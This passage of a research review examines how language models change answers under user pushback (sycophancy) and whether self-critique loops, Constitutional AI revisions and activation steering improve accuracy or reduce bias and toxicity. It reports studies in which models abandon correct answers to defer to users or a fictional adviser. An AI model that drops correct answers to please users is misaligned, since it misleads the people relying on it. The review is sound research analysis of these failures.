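The design may explain much of the difference. Only the mildest of the four rebuttals was a plain contradiction. The others added a claim of expertise, then an argument, then an invented citation. Both percentages are shares of all cases rather than recovery and harm rates, so they also depend on how many answers the model got wrong at first. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, objects that SycEval's overall rate counts justified corrections as sycophancy, along with cases where the model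 gives in. SycEval therefore separates helpful changes from harmful ones, but it doesn't show whether a model changed its answer out of deference or uncertainty.

A rebuttal can also give away an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that benchmarks usually don't vary whether the user names an alternative. *Not One Belief* (2026) varied this separately from the statement that the model is wrong. For short factual questions, the named answer accounted for almost all of the rebuttal's effect.

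*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, even when the pushback named no answer, a Qwen and a Llama model gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. This gap alone does not mean that a model gives up right answers more readily than wrong ones, because a model that gives up a wrong answer can switch to another wrong one. On four-option questions, a model that dropped 42% of all its answers and picked at random among the other three options would correct 14% of its mistakes.

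The same study found no form of pressure that was effective on every model. Asking "Are you sure?" affected the Qwen model more than claims of authority or emotional appeals did, while emotional appeals affected the Llama model most.

### Stubbornness and overreaction

Experiments with a doubting user mix two influences on the model, its own earlier answer and the user's objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated them in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two answers. A second prompt then gave advice from a fictional model with a stated accuracy, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. In half the conditions, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx". This removed the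 answer completely, which is impossible with a human participant.

Without advice, Gemma sometimes changed its first answer when that answer was hidden, but never when it was visible. The researchers used the hidden-answer condition as a baseline for random switching. Across all conditions, Gemma changed 32.5% of hidden answers and 13.1% of visible ones. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, the rates were similar (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden). Seeing an answer therefore made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the answer was presented as its own.

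Opposing advice had the reverse effect, and Bayes' rule shows how large that effect should have been. If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma was much easier to move:

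| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which Gemma should switch | Confidence below which it usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row matters most because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but 1.1 times as far after supporting advice.

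Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation, since a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement. They propose two separate tendencies, one to stay consistent with its own answer when that answer is visible and one to overreact to contradiction. These would explain why the same model can keep its answer in one conversation and give it up too easily in another. The argument applies less clearly to users, because the adviser was another model and Gemma may respond differently to a person's doubt. The researchers also suggest that training on human preferences may cause the overreaction, in which case it would be related to sycophancy.

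*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separates the two in another way, by looking only at questions on which the model seems certain and treating any yielding that remains as true sycophancy. In its tests on a set of medical diagnosis questions, Qwen 2.5 32B yielded to pushback 52.3% of the time overall and 48.9% of the time when it had shown no uncertainty, so low confidence explained little of this model's yielding. But a model that is certain could also be treating the pushback as evidence, so the yielding in that 48.9% is not necessarily deference.

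### Tests on newer models

Expressing doubt now has little effect on some models but still makes others change their answers. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four leading models 200 reasoning and maths questions and challenged their answers with phrases such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". Some models gave up correct answers, while others strongly resisted the challenges. The accuracy of their first answers did not by itself explain the difference.

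Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran the most thorough set of controls, with about 760,000 replayed conversations and eleven models. Each model judged whether the action in a short moral story was wrong or acceptable. A user line then either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the verdict without offering another. For every conversation, a matched control deleted that line and kept everything else, including the request to answer again. The table shows how many more verdicts changed than in the control, in percentage points:

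| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini would appear steady in a test that used only "Are you sure?", as would Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a test that used only opposing opinions. Claude Opus 5 barely changed its judgements under either. These are moral judgements, not facts, so the figures cannot be compared directly with the 46% from 2023.

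Huang and Zhang also sampled each model's verdict 21 times beforehand to measure its uncertainty. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts were fairly evenly split, an opposing opinion raised the rate at which it changed its verdict by 91.7 points. When all 21 verdicts agreed, the increase was 17.5 points. Models change their verdicts much more readily when they are uncertain, but seemingly settled verdicts made up most of the test and still contributed about half of the total effect in the most affected models. Some of that may be hidden uncertainty, since a model that gives the other verdict up to 13% of the time could plausibly give the same verdict 21 times in a row.

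A further control showed that some changes only look like deference. The researchers replaced the model's usual verdict in the conversation with one it rarely gives. When then given an opposing opinion, nine of the ten models in this analysis returned to their usual verdict more often than in the control, by 32.5 to 76.8 points. A user who challenges an uncharacteristic answer may seem to have persuaded the model when it was likely to return to its usual answer anyway.

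The answer format also affects the results. When models had to answer yes or no, pressure made them more likely to answer "no", whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. Answering "no" to these two questions gives opposite verdicts, so part of the apparent change in judgment was a preference for the word "no".

On arithmetic problems, where a change is clearly right or wrong, one model reworked the problem when challenged and corrected itself. Another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Placing a full derivation in the model's earlier turn could make it keep its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

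## Experiments on self-critique in reasoning tasks

In a self-correction loop, a model writes a critique of its answer before revising it, rather than just being asked "Are you sure?" On problems with a right answer, such loops removed two thirds of a model's errors in one experiment and halved a model's accuracy in another. Some of this variation comes from differences in the problems and models, but much of it comes from what the experimenters compared.

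### The loop and its first results

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its standard form. A single model does all the work, under three different prompts:

1. Answer: the model reads the question x and writes a first answer, y₀.
2. Critique: the model reads x and its latest answer, yₜ, and writes feedback, fₜ.
3. Stop rule: if the feedback indicates that nothing needs fixing, or the loop has reached its limit, the harness returns yₜ.
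4. Revise: otherwise the model reads x with all its earlier answers and feedback, writes yₜ₊₁, and goes back to step 2.

Self-correction was limited to four rounds. The critique prompt contained examples of feedback that named a specific fault and a fix. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, good feedback would be that the loop is slow and should be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

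Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4 sped up 27.3% of a set of programs at the first attempt and 36.0% after revision. When it had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, its score for including them rose from 15% to 45%. Some of the largest gains are harder to interpret. In the dialogue task, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but the two figures add up to 100 for every model tested. They appear to be the shares of votes for the first and revised replies in a single comparison, so the reported gain of 49.2 points would be the revised reply's margin over the first.

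School maths was the exception, with almost no improvement. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was that everything looked good, so the feedback rarely identified anything to revise. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5%. Later critics made this result famous, but it was already in the paper that popularised self-critique.

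### Stopping with the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined two other methods with large reported gains on reasoning, RCI and Reflexion. Both used oracle labels, meaning that the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds with the key, and then without it, on GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts).

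| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds with the key | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Using the answer key to decide which answers to revise protects correct answers, but it also makes guessing look like correction. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, a program that kept GPT-3.5's right answers and replaced each wrong one with another option at random would reach about 86% accuracy after two rounds, not far below the 89.7% in the table.

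The prompt partly explains the worse results in the last column, because its instruction to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yoghurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to look for problems, it responded that it had made a mistake. On CommonsenseQA, where wrong options often sound relevant, a model prompted to find a fault can easily generate a reason to switch answers.

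Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral self-critique prompts, which reduced the loss of accuracy in some cases but did not improve on the original answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% on GSM8K at first and 91.0% after a prompt to verify whether its answer was correct, a difference of one question in 200. Llama-2-70b fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round with that prompt, and to 43.5% with another that described the answer as possibly right or possibly wrong. The measured harm from self-critique therefore depends on the prompt used.

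### Weak first prompts and unequal computation

A self-critique loop can also appear to help because the critique prompt supplies an instruction that the first prompt should have made clear. In the constrained writing task from *Self-Refine*, the first prompt did not clearly state that the text had to include every word on the list, but the critique prompt told the model to look for missing words. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a later version of GPT-3.5, and the loop raised the score for including the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph with all of the words. The first attempt now scored 81.8%, and running the loop lowered the score to 75.1%.

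The other common fault is to compare several calls to a model with one. A single round of critique takes three calls, for the answer, the critique and the revision. The same budget would buy three independent answers and a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. Suppose a model gets a question right in 60% of attempts and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of three attempts is right 65% of the time, and the majority of nine 73%, without anyone criticising anything. (If the wrong answer is the more common one, voting makes matters worse.)

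Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's solutions and answer again. A single attempt without debate scored 76.7% on GSM8K.

| Responses used | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by more than six points over a single answer, but plain voting with the same number of responses was more accurate. The second round of debate used three more responses and did not improve accuracy.

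*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, separates two questions: whether a model can improve an answer using only its own abilities, and whether a system can improve on the best first answer it could have produced with the same outside information. The survey found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful correction on general tasks. It found that correction succeeded when reliable external feedback was available, when developers had trained models for correction on a large scale, and on a few tasks unusually suited to it.

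### Finding an error and fixing one

If a self-correction loop fails, the model may have missed the mistake or found it but been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated these two problems in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of swapped objects, and labelled the first mistake in each. People without special expertise did most of the labelling and agreed almost perfectly.

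The models had to name the step with the first mistake or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time, compared with about 15% for GPT-3.5. Results varied widely with the puzzle and the prompt. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, it was right on 90.7% of the object-tracking solutions but only 10.3% of the logical deduction solutions.

The models also raised more false alarms on flawless solutions when they judged each step separately than when they judged the whole solution at once. This may be because false alarms accumulate across steps. A checker that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps would find fault with about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

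When Tyen and colleagues told the models where the mistake was and had them retry from there, the models corrected many wrong answers and spoiled few right ones. The location is oracle information too, since it also reveals that a mistake exists. The experiment therefore identifies finding mistakes as the bottleneck but doesn't show how to overcome it. A small classifier trained on other kinds of puzzle found mistakes better than a prompted large model did, which suggests that a separate checker could help. Most of the models were also given PaLM 2's mistakes to read instead of their own.

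Later work has found the same weakness in other settings. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models the reference solution to a maths problem alongside a student's faulty one, and they still struggled to locate the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* had models guess where their own errors lay, then used the guess as a hint. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its wrong answers without a hint and 15.5% with one, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. The paper reports that hints hurt all three models, but its table shows DeepSeek correcting 5 of 30 errors without them and 8 with them. These results don't contradict Tyen and colleagues, because the hints came from the models themselves and were presumably often wrong.

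The same paper found that GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong, compared with 10.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. However, the test included only wrong solutions, so a model that judged every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang measured recovery and harm on a much larger scale, with 29 open-weight models and three tests. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

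The models changed many answers in both directions, which the totals don't show. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, the largest gain on that test. It corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones, a harm rate of 19.1%. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. Its recovery rate of 35.0% was much higher than its harm rate of 5.4%, but it still lost accuracy because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

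In a separate test on BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five revision instructions, ranging from strongly favouring the old answer to strongly favouring a new one. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and the more strongly an instruction favoured a new answer, the more correct answers the models lost.

Some of the gains on Corr2Cause may not reflect better reasoning. Three models scored exactly 84.77% with their first answers, apparently because they always answered "no", which is correct for that share of the questions. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after a prompt to correct its answer if the premises did not justify it. It may have learned from the critique, or it may have started answering "no" to almost everything, which would produce nearly the same overall score.

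### Problems whose answers are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tried self-critique on several kinds of task, including logical satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem lists clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₄ is false", and the solver must set every variable so that all the clauses hold. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but verifying one only requires checking each clause.

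On 234 of these problems, one round of revision removed about 66% of errors on average across five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. Mistral spoiled about 6% of its right answers, and the other four models spoiled fewer than 1%. (One of the five, Gemini 3 Pro, had only seven errors to remove, and removed them all.)

Other tasks showed much less improvement. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, Haiku fell from 35.0% to 34.5% and Mistral from 27.8% to 26.5%. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should point to some words on the board and not to others. Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell, while the other four models improved.

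Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate 23 types of BBEH puzzle for how easily someone could verify an answer. These ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65), as did ratings of how much reasoning a puzzle required (0.54). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations. Verifiability was only a rough guide to the gain, since zebra puzzles were rated fairly low for it and the highest-rated type, which involves matching brackets, gained only 3.1 points.

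The SAT result is the strongest in this literature for intrinsic self-correction, but two design faults from earlier studies could account for part of it. The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfies every clause. The second told the model to act as a sceptical verifier, explained how to evaluate a clause, and told it to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues checked that the second prompt added no new facts about the task, but it did add a method that the first prompt lacked. A fair comparison would use a first prompt that tells the model to test its assignment clause by clause before answering. They also included no baseline with equal computation. Majority voting is a poor fit for SAT because correct solutions can differ, but the baseline could have the model write several assignments and pick one that passes its own check.

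On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains look more like the result of the random switching described earlier than of correction. Haiku's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it changed 77% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but changed 63% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

Self-critique can lower accuracy even when answers are easy to check. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran *Self-Refine* on newer models with five tasks. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and an answer takes seconds to check. After one round, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7% to 52.0% accuracy because it changed 37.8% of all its answers from right to wrong and only 5.1% from wrong to right. GPT-4o improved from 17.3% to 33.7% on the same puzzles. Averaged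 over the five tasks, *Self-Refine* lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by three to eight points and raised GPT-4o's by two.

Wan and colleagues had more success when the model set the criticism aside and restated the problem, listing its variables, constraints and general type before trying again. Average accuracy rose for all four models, from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The worry about first prompts applies here too, because restating the problem might help as much on the first attempt and make correction unnecessary.

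### Answers that the software cannot read

All of these scores depend on a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the model reaches its output limit before answering or doesn't use the required format, the program finds no answer and marks the response wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) shows that formatting repairs can be mistaken for self-correction.

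Suppose a model gives readable right answers to 70 of 100 questions, readable wrong answers to 15, and breaks off before the answer on the remaining 15. On revision it repeats all 85 readable answers and finishes the other 15, of which 10 turn out to be right. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, although the model has not changed its mind about anything. Chen and colleagues split every change in accuracy into three parts:

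change in accuracy = change where both answers are readable + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

They applied this to 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen and Gemma models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest gain, 14.5 points for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, shrank to 0.7 points on questions where both answers were readable. Gemma's gains of up to 4 points vanished. Only the two smallest models often changed readable answers, usually for the worse. Short factual questions were an exception, with a real gain of 3 points for one model.

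Formatting problems could make self-critique appear to hurt accuracy as easily as help it. In an early version of the experiment, the prompts contained a placeholder for the answer, which models sometimes copied literally, and the request for revision led to long replies that the token limit cut off. When Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts and reran eight combinations, the effect reversed in four of them. For example, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model went from losing 5.3 points on MMLU to gaining 8.0.

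Revision might have changed the model's answer even where an answer was unreadable, so the researchers ran a further test. They kept each piece of reasoning as the model had written it, added a phrase that introduces the final answer, and restricted the next token to the valid options, which made every answer readable. Across the six combinations in which at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the part of it that came from cases where both answers had been readable. (The paper counts eight such combinations, but only six in its table meet that threshold.) On MMLU, 5 points of the larger models' gains remained. Either revision did improve some of those answers, or the added phrase prompted a little further reasoning.

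The same thing might explain the large gains in Zhang's study that began from suspiciously low scores. Llama-3.1-70B started at 35.5% on GSM8K, whereas the older Llama-2-70b scored 62.0% on a sample of the same problems in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A newer model of the same size should not be that much worse at school maths. Zhang's first prompts may have left some models no room to show their working, or the software may have failed to read many answers.

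Zhang documents several cases in which the scoring method greatly affected the results. Qwen2.5-32B initially scored 37.9% on GSM8K. After revision, it scored 37.1% when a rule selected between the old and new answers, but 0.0% when Zhang scored the new answers directly. Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly to 36.1% in one set of runs and fell to about 8% in another. On BoolQ, revision took the 123-billion-parameter Devstral from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the drop is hard to explain by bad reasoning alone.

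The published evidence does not settle whether formatting explains Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 25.5 points. Zhang reports the number of unreadable answers for only two models on GSM8K, and those numbers were small. Formatting could account for Llama's whole gain only if at least a quarter of its first answers had been unreadable. Chen and colleagues saw rates that high in two much larger models, which they accessed through a free online service. One of them, Tencent's Hy3, gained 27.5 points on MMLU without changing any readable answer. Until someone publishes the same breakdown for Llama-3.1-8B, its gain should not count as evidence that self-critique improves reasoning.

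The argument also applies to results on the other side of the dispute. In the study by Wan and colleagues, a checklist-based method lowered o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 86.7% to 0.0%. Bad reasoning alone would still have produced a few correct answers.

### Choosing which answers to revise

Zhang also tested selective revision, the approach that *MarkovScale* takes. Zhang used small classifiers, called gates, to choose which first answers to revise, based on features such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those selected by the gate raised it to 86.0%.

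In other tests, the gate added little or blocked useful revisions. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 43.6%, so nearly all of that model's gain came from revision rather than the gate. On Corr2Cause, it kept Qwen3-Coder-30B at its original 56.1%, when revising every answer would have given 83.7%. Zhang then had a program choose whether to never revise, always revise or use the gate for each model and test. In 10 of the 82 cases, its choice scored below the model's first answers. These figures may overstate how well the method works, since Zhang could not confirm for every case that the questions used to tune the gate were separate from those used to test it.

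Chen and colleagues explain why gates may work poorly once formatting problems are set aside. Their smallest models changed enough answers for a good gate to be useful, but the models' confidence didn't predict well enough which changes would help. The larger models had more informative confidence but hardly ever changed a readable answer. Even a perfect gate would have gained them at most 3.6 points over the better of always revising and never revising. Only one combination of model and task looked promising, and the gate chosen in advance gained half a point there.

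They also tested a published prompt with instructions to keep the answer if confident and update it otherwise. The original study had reported a rise from 74.9% to 77.1% for a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. With the same wording, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 81.8% to 81.5% and the 9-billion-parameter one from 89.5% to 85.5%. The answer had to go between double hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings, so formatting again caused some of the loss.

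### Whether stronger models correct fewer of their errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposed that stronger models make "deeper" errors, based on what it calls the accuracy-correction paradox. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek's model had the highest accuracy, 94.0%, but corrected only 16.7% of its errors in one round, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku.

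The sample is too small to support the claim. DeepSeek made 30 errors and corrected 5 of them. If it had corrected three more, its correction rate would have matched GPT-3.5's. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

With up to three rounds, the gap is much wider, with DeepSeek correcting 20.0% of its errors, GPT-3.5 67.9% and Claude 60.8%. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but each model revised only its own wrong answers, so the models worked on different problems. DeepSeek is a strong model, so the 30 problems it got wrong were probably harder, and any faults in the answer key would make up a larger share of them. A better test would have all the models revise wrong answers to the same questions. The evidence about deeper errors is also weak, because the models classified their own mistakes, including the many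 that Claude had failed to recognise. The models were also not given correct answers to revise, so the paper cannot show whether the loop would have helped any of them overall.

All three models are old, and results from newer ones do not show a consistent trend. The following rates come from the counts that Stav and colleagues published for SAT and for the short-answer puzzles in BBEH:

| Model | SAT, first accuracy | SAT, errors corrected | BBEH, first accuracy | BBEH, errors corrected |
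|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 17% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 29% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 81% | 9% |

On SAT, the more accurate models tended to correct a larger share of their errors. On BBEH, the strongest model corrected the smallest share, as the paradox predicts, but among the other four, the more accurate models if anything corrected a larger share. Zhang's results on GSM8K are similarly mixed. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy and corrected 35% of its errors, a DeepSeek reasoning model started at 80% and corrected 48%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92% and corrected 27 of its 99 errors. Whether a very accurate model's remaining errors are harder to correct seems to depend on the task.

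### Design, task or model

The original dispute was mostly about experimental design. Both *Self-Refine* and its critics reported that self-critique did nothing for school maths without outside help, and the larger gains on reasoning came from studies that used the answer key. On constrained writing, a clearer first prompt removed self-critique's advantage. Formatting problems are another design fault, and the most awkward one, because they can raise or lower a result and can't be detected from a table of accuracies.

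The differences between tasks are also real. Stav and colleagues used the same procedure for all the short-answer puzzles in BBEH, and for all the multiple-choice ones, yet average changes ranged from a 16-point gain to a 4-point loss. A weak first prompt could inflate all the gains, but it would not readily explain why film recommendations got worse. Models also differ under the same conditions. Given the same prompt, Haiku discarded nearly all of its Codenames clues while Gemini Pro kept most of its own, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 differed in the same way on the Game of 24.

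The size of the remaining benefit is unknown. Neither Zhang nor Stav and colleagues compared revision with using the same amount of computation for more first attempts. SAT would be a good task for this comparison. The first prompt would already include the instructions for checking, and the experiment would record every answer the software failed to read.

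## Self-correction of bias and toxicity, in answers and in activations

Developers also use self-correction to make a model's answers less biased or offensive. These tasks often have no single right answer, so experimenters use measures such as how often answers follow a stereotype or how toxic a classifier rates them. Researchers have also measured how a correction prompt changes the model's activations.

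### Asking a model to avoid bias

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic assistants of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They called the ability to avoid bias when asked "moral self-correction", although the request came before the answer and the model had no draft to revise.

Their main test was BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. There isn't enough information to tell, so the right answer is "can't be determined". The researchers asked each question on its own, then with a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, and then with both the request and a prefilled opening that led the model to reason about how to avoid them. On a scale where 1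 means every answer fits a negative stereotype, the largest model scored about 0.20 on the questions alone. The request reduced this score by about 43%, and the request with reasoning reduced it by about 84%.

The request began to work at 22 billion parameters. On BBQ, this is partly because smaller models had bias scores near zero even without the request, as a model that picks people at random would. A pronoun test gives better evidence of a threshold. Without the request, models of every size used "her" for an occupation in a way that correlated with the share of women in that job, at about 0.6. The request lowered this correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. With reasoning, the correlation fell close to 0 in the largest model, mostly because it wrote "their". When the same model was told to match the employment statistics, the correlation rose close to 1. Ganguli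 and colleagues took no position on which result was fairer.

The threshold has not held for later models. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes it, and the experiments below found large effects in models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters.

### A loop that produced training data

A few months earlier, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had built a true self-correction loop in *Constitutional AI*. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people or models had written to elicit harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They did this four times per prompt, each time using one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, to guide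 the critique and the rewrite.

They ran the loop on about 183,000 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers. The training pairs left out the first answers and the critiques, so the new model learned to give answers like the revised ones on its first attempt. A further stage used reinforcement learning, with a model comparing pairs of answers using similar principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes both stages as part of training its Claude models.

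A separate scoring model, trained on human judgements, rated each round of revisions less harmful than the one before, but also less helpful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but in large models it made almost no difference. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers.

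### Measuring the shift that a prompt causes

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that a correction prompt works in the same way as activation steering. To test this, they had a model write an answer and revise it, and then calculated the shift in its activations at each layer:

shift = average activation over the revised answer − average activation over the first answer

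They built steering vectors separately, from text that the model had not written:

steering vector = average activation over clean texts − average activation over toxic texts

They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 1) and (2, 2) have a similarity of 0.89. Activations have thousands of dimensions, where two random directions nearly always have a similarity close to 0.

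The researchers tested six open-weight models on four tasks, each with 500 test prompts. In two tasks, a model completed sentence fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and then revised its completion to be non-toxic or toxic. In the other two, it wrote an action for a character in a situation from the Moral Stories dataset, and then revised the action to follow or violate social norms. As a control, the researchers asked for revisions that were only more concise.

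The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after one round with the more strongly worded prompts. The researchers used toxic fragments for the first task and non-toxic ones for the second.

| Model | Asked to remove toxicity | Asked to add toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 0.63 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 → 0.19 | 0.02 → 0.78 |
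| Mistral-7B | 0.27 → 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.73 |
| Zephyr-7B alpha | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.02 → 0.71 |
| Zephyr-7B beta | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.02 → 0.60 |

Three more rounds changed little. In the story tasks, a classifier estimated the probability that an action followed social norms. This probability averaged 0.85 to 0.92 for the first actions, about 0.99 after a request for a moral revision, and less than 0.09 after a request for an immoral one. The paper reports that weaker wording removed the effect of negative instructions, but its results only partly support this. The weaker request for toxicity had a much smaller effect, while the weaker request for immoral actions still lowered the probability by 0.72 to 0.87.

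Requests for clean or moral revisions shifted activations along the steering vectors towards the clean or moral side, and the opposite requests shifted them away from it. The similarity between the shifts and the steering vectors was strongest near the last layers. For random directions, the similarity averaged about 0.001. Requests for concision had a weaker effect than the moral instructions. The pattern also held for steering vectors built from unrelated collections of text.

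To test causation, Lee and colleagues averaged the shift over 200 other prompts and added the average to the model's activations while the model read an ordinary request, with no correction prompt or earlier draft. They tried several layers and strengths and reported the strongest effect for each model. The added shift lowered toxicity more than the strongly worded prompt did in all six models, and raised it more than the prompt did in five. Neither the shift nor the ordinary steering vector was consistently more effective.

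### Why the shift could outperform the prompt

The experimenter can make the added shift stronger than the one the prompt produced. In the Bayesian formula described earlier, steering adds to the log odds in proportion to its strength. Suppose the log odds of a clean completion are −1, a probability of 0.27. If the prompt adds 1, the probability rises to 0.50. A shift in the same direction at three times the strength would add 3 instead, raising the probability to 0.88.

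The toxic draft may also make the correction prompt less effective, because it stays in the model's input during revision and makes similar words more likely. Lee and colleagues added the shift before the model had written anything, so there was no toxic draft to continue. Averaging the shift over 200 prompts may also help, because it cancels out details of individual answers and keeps what the revisions have in common.

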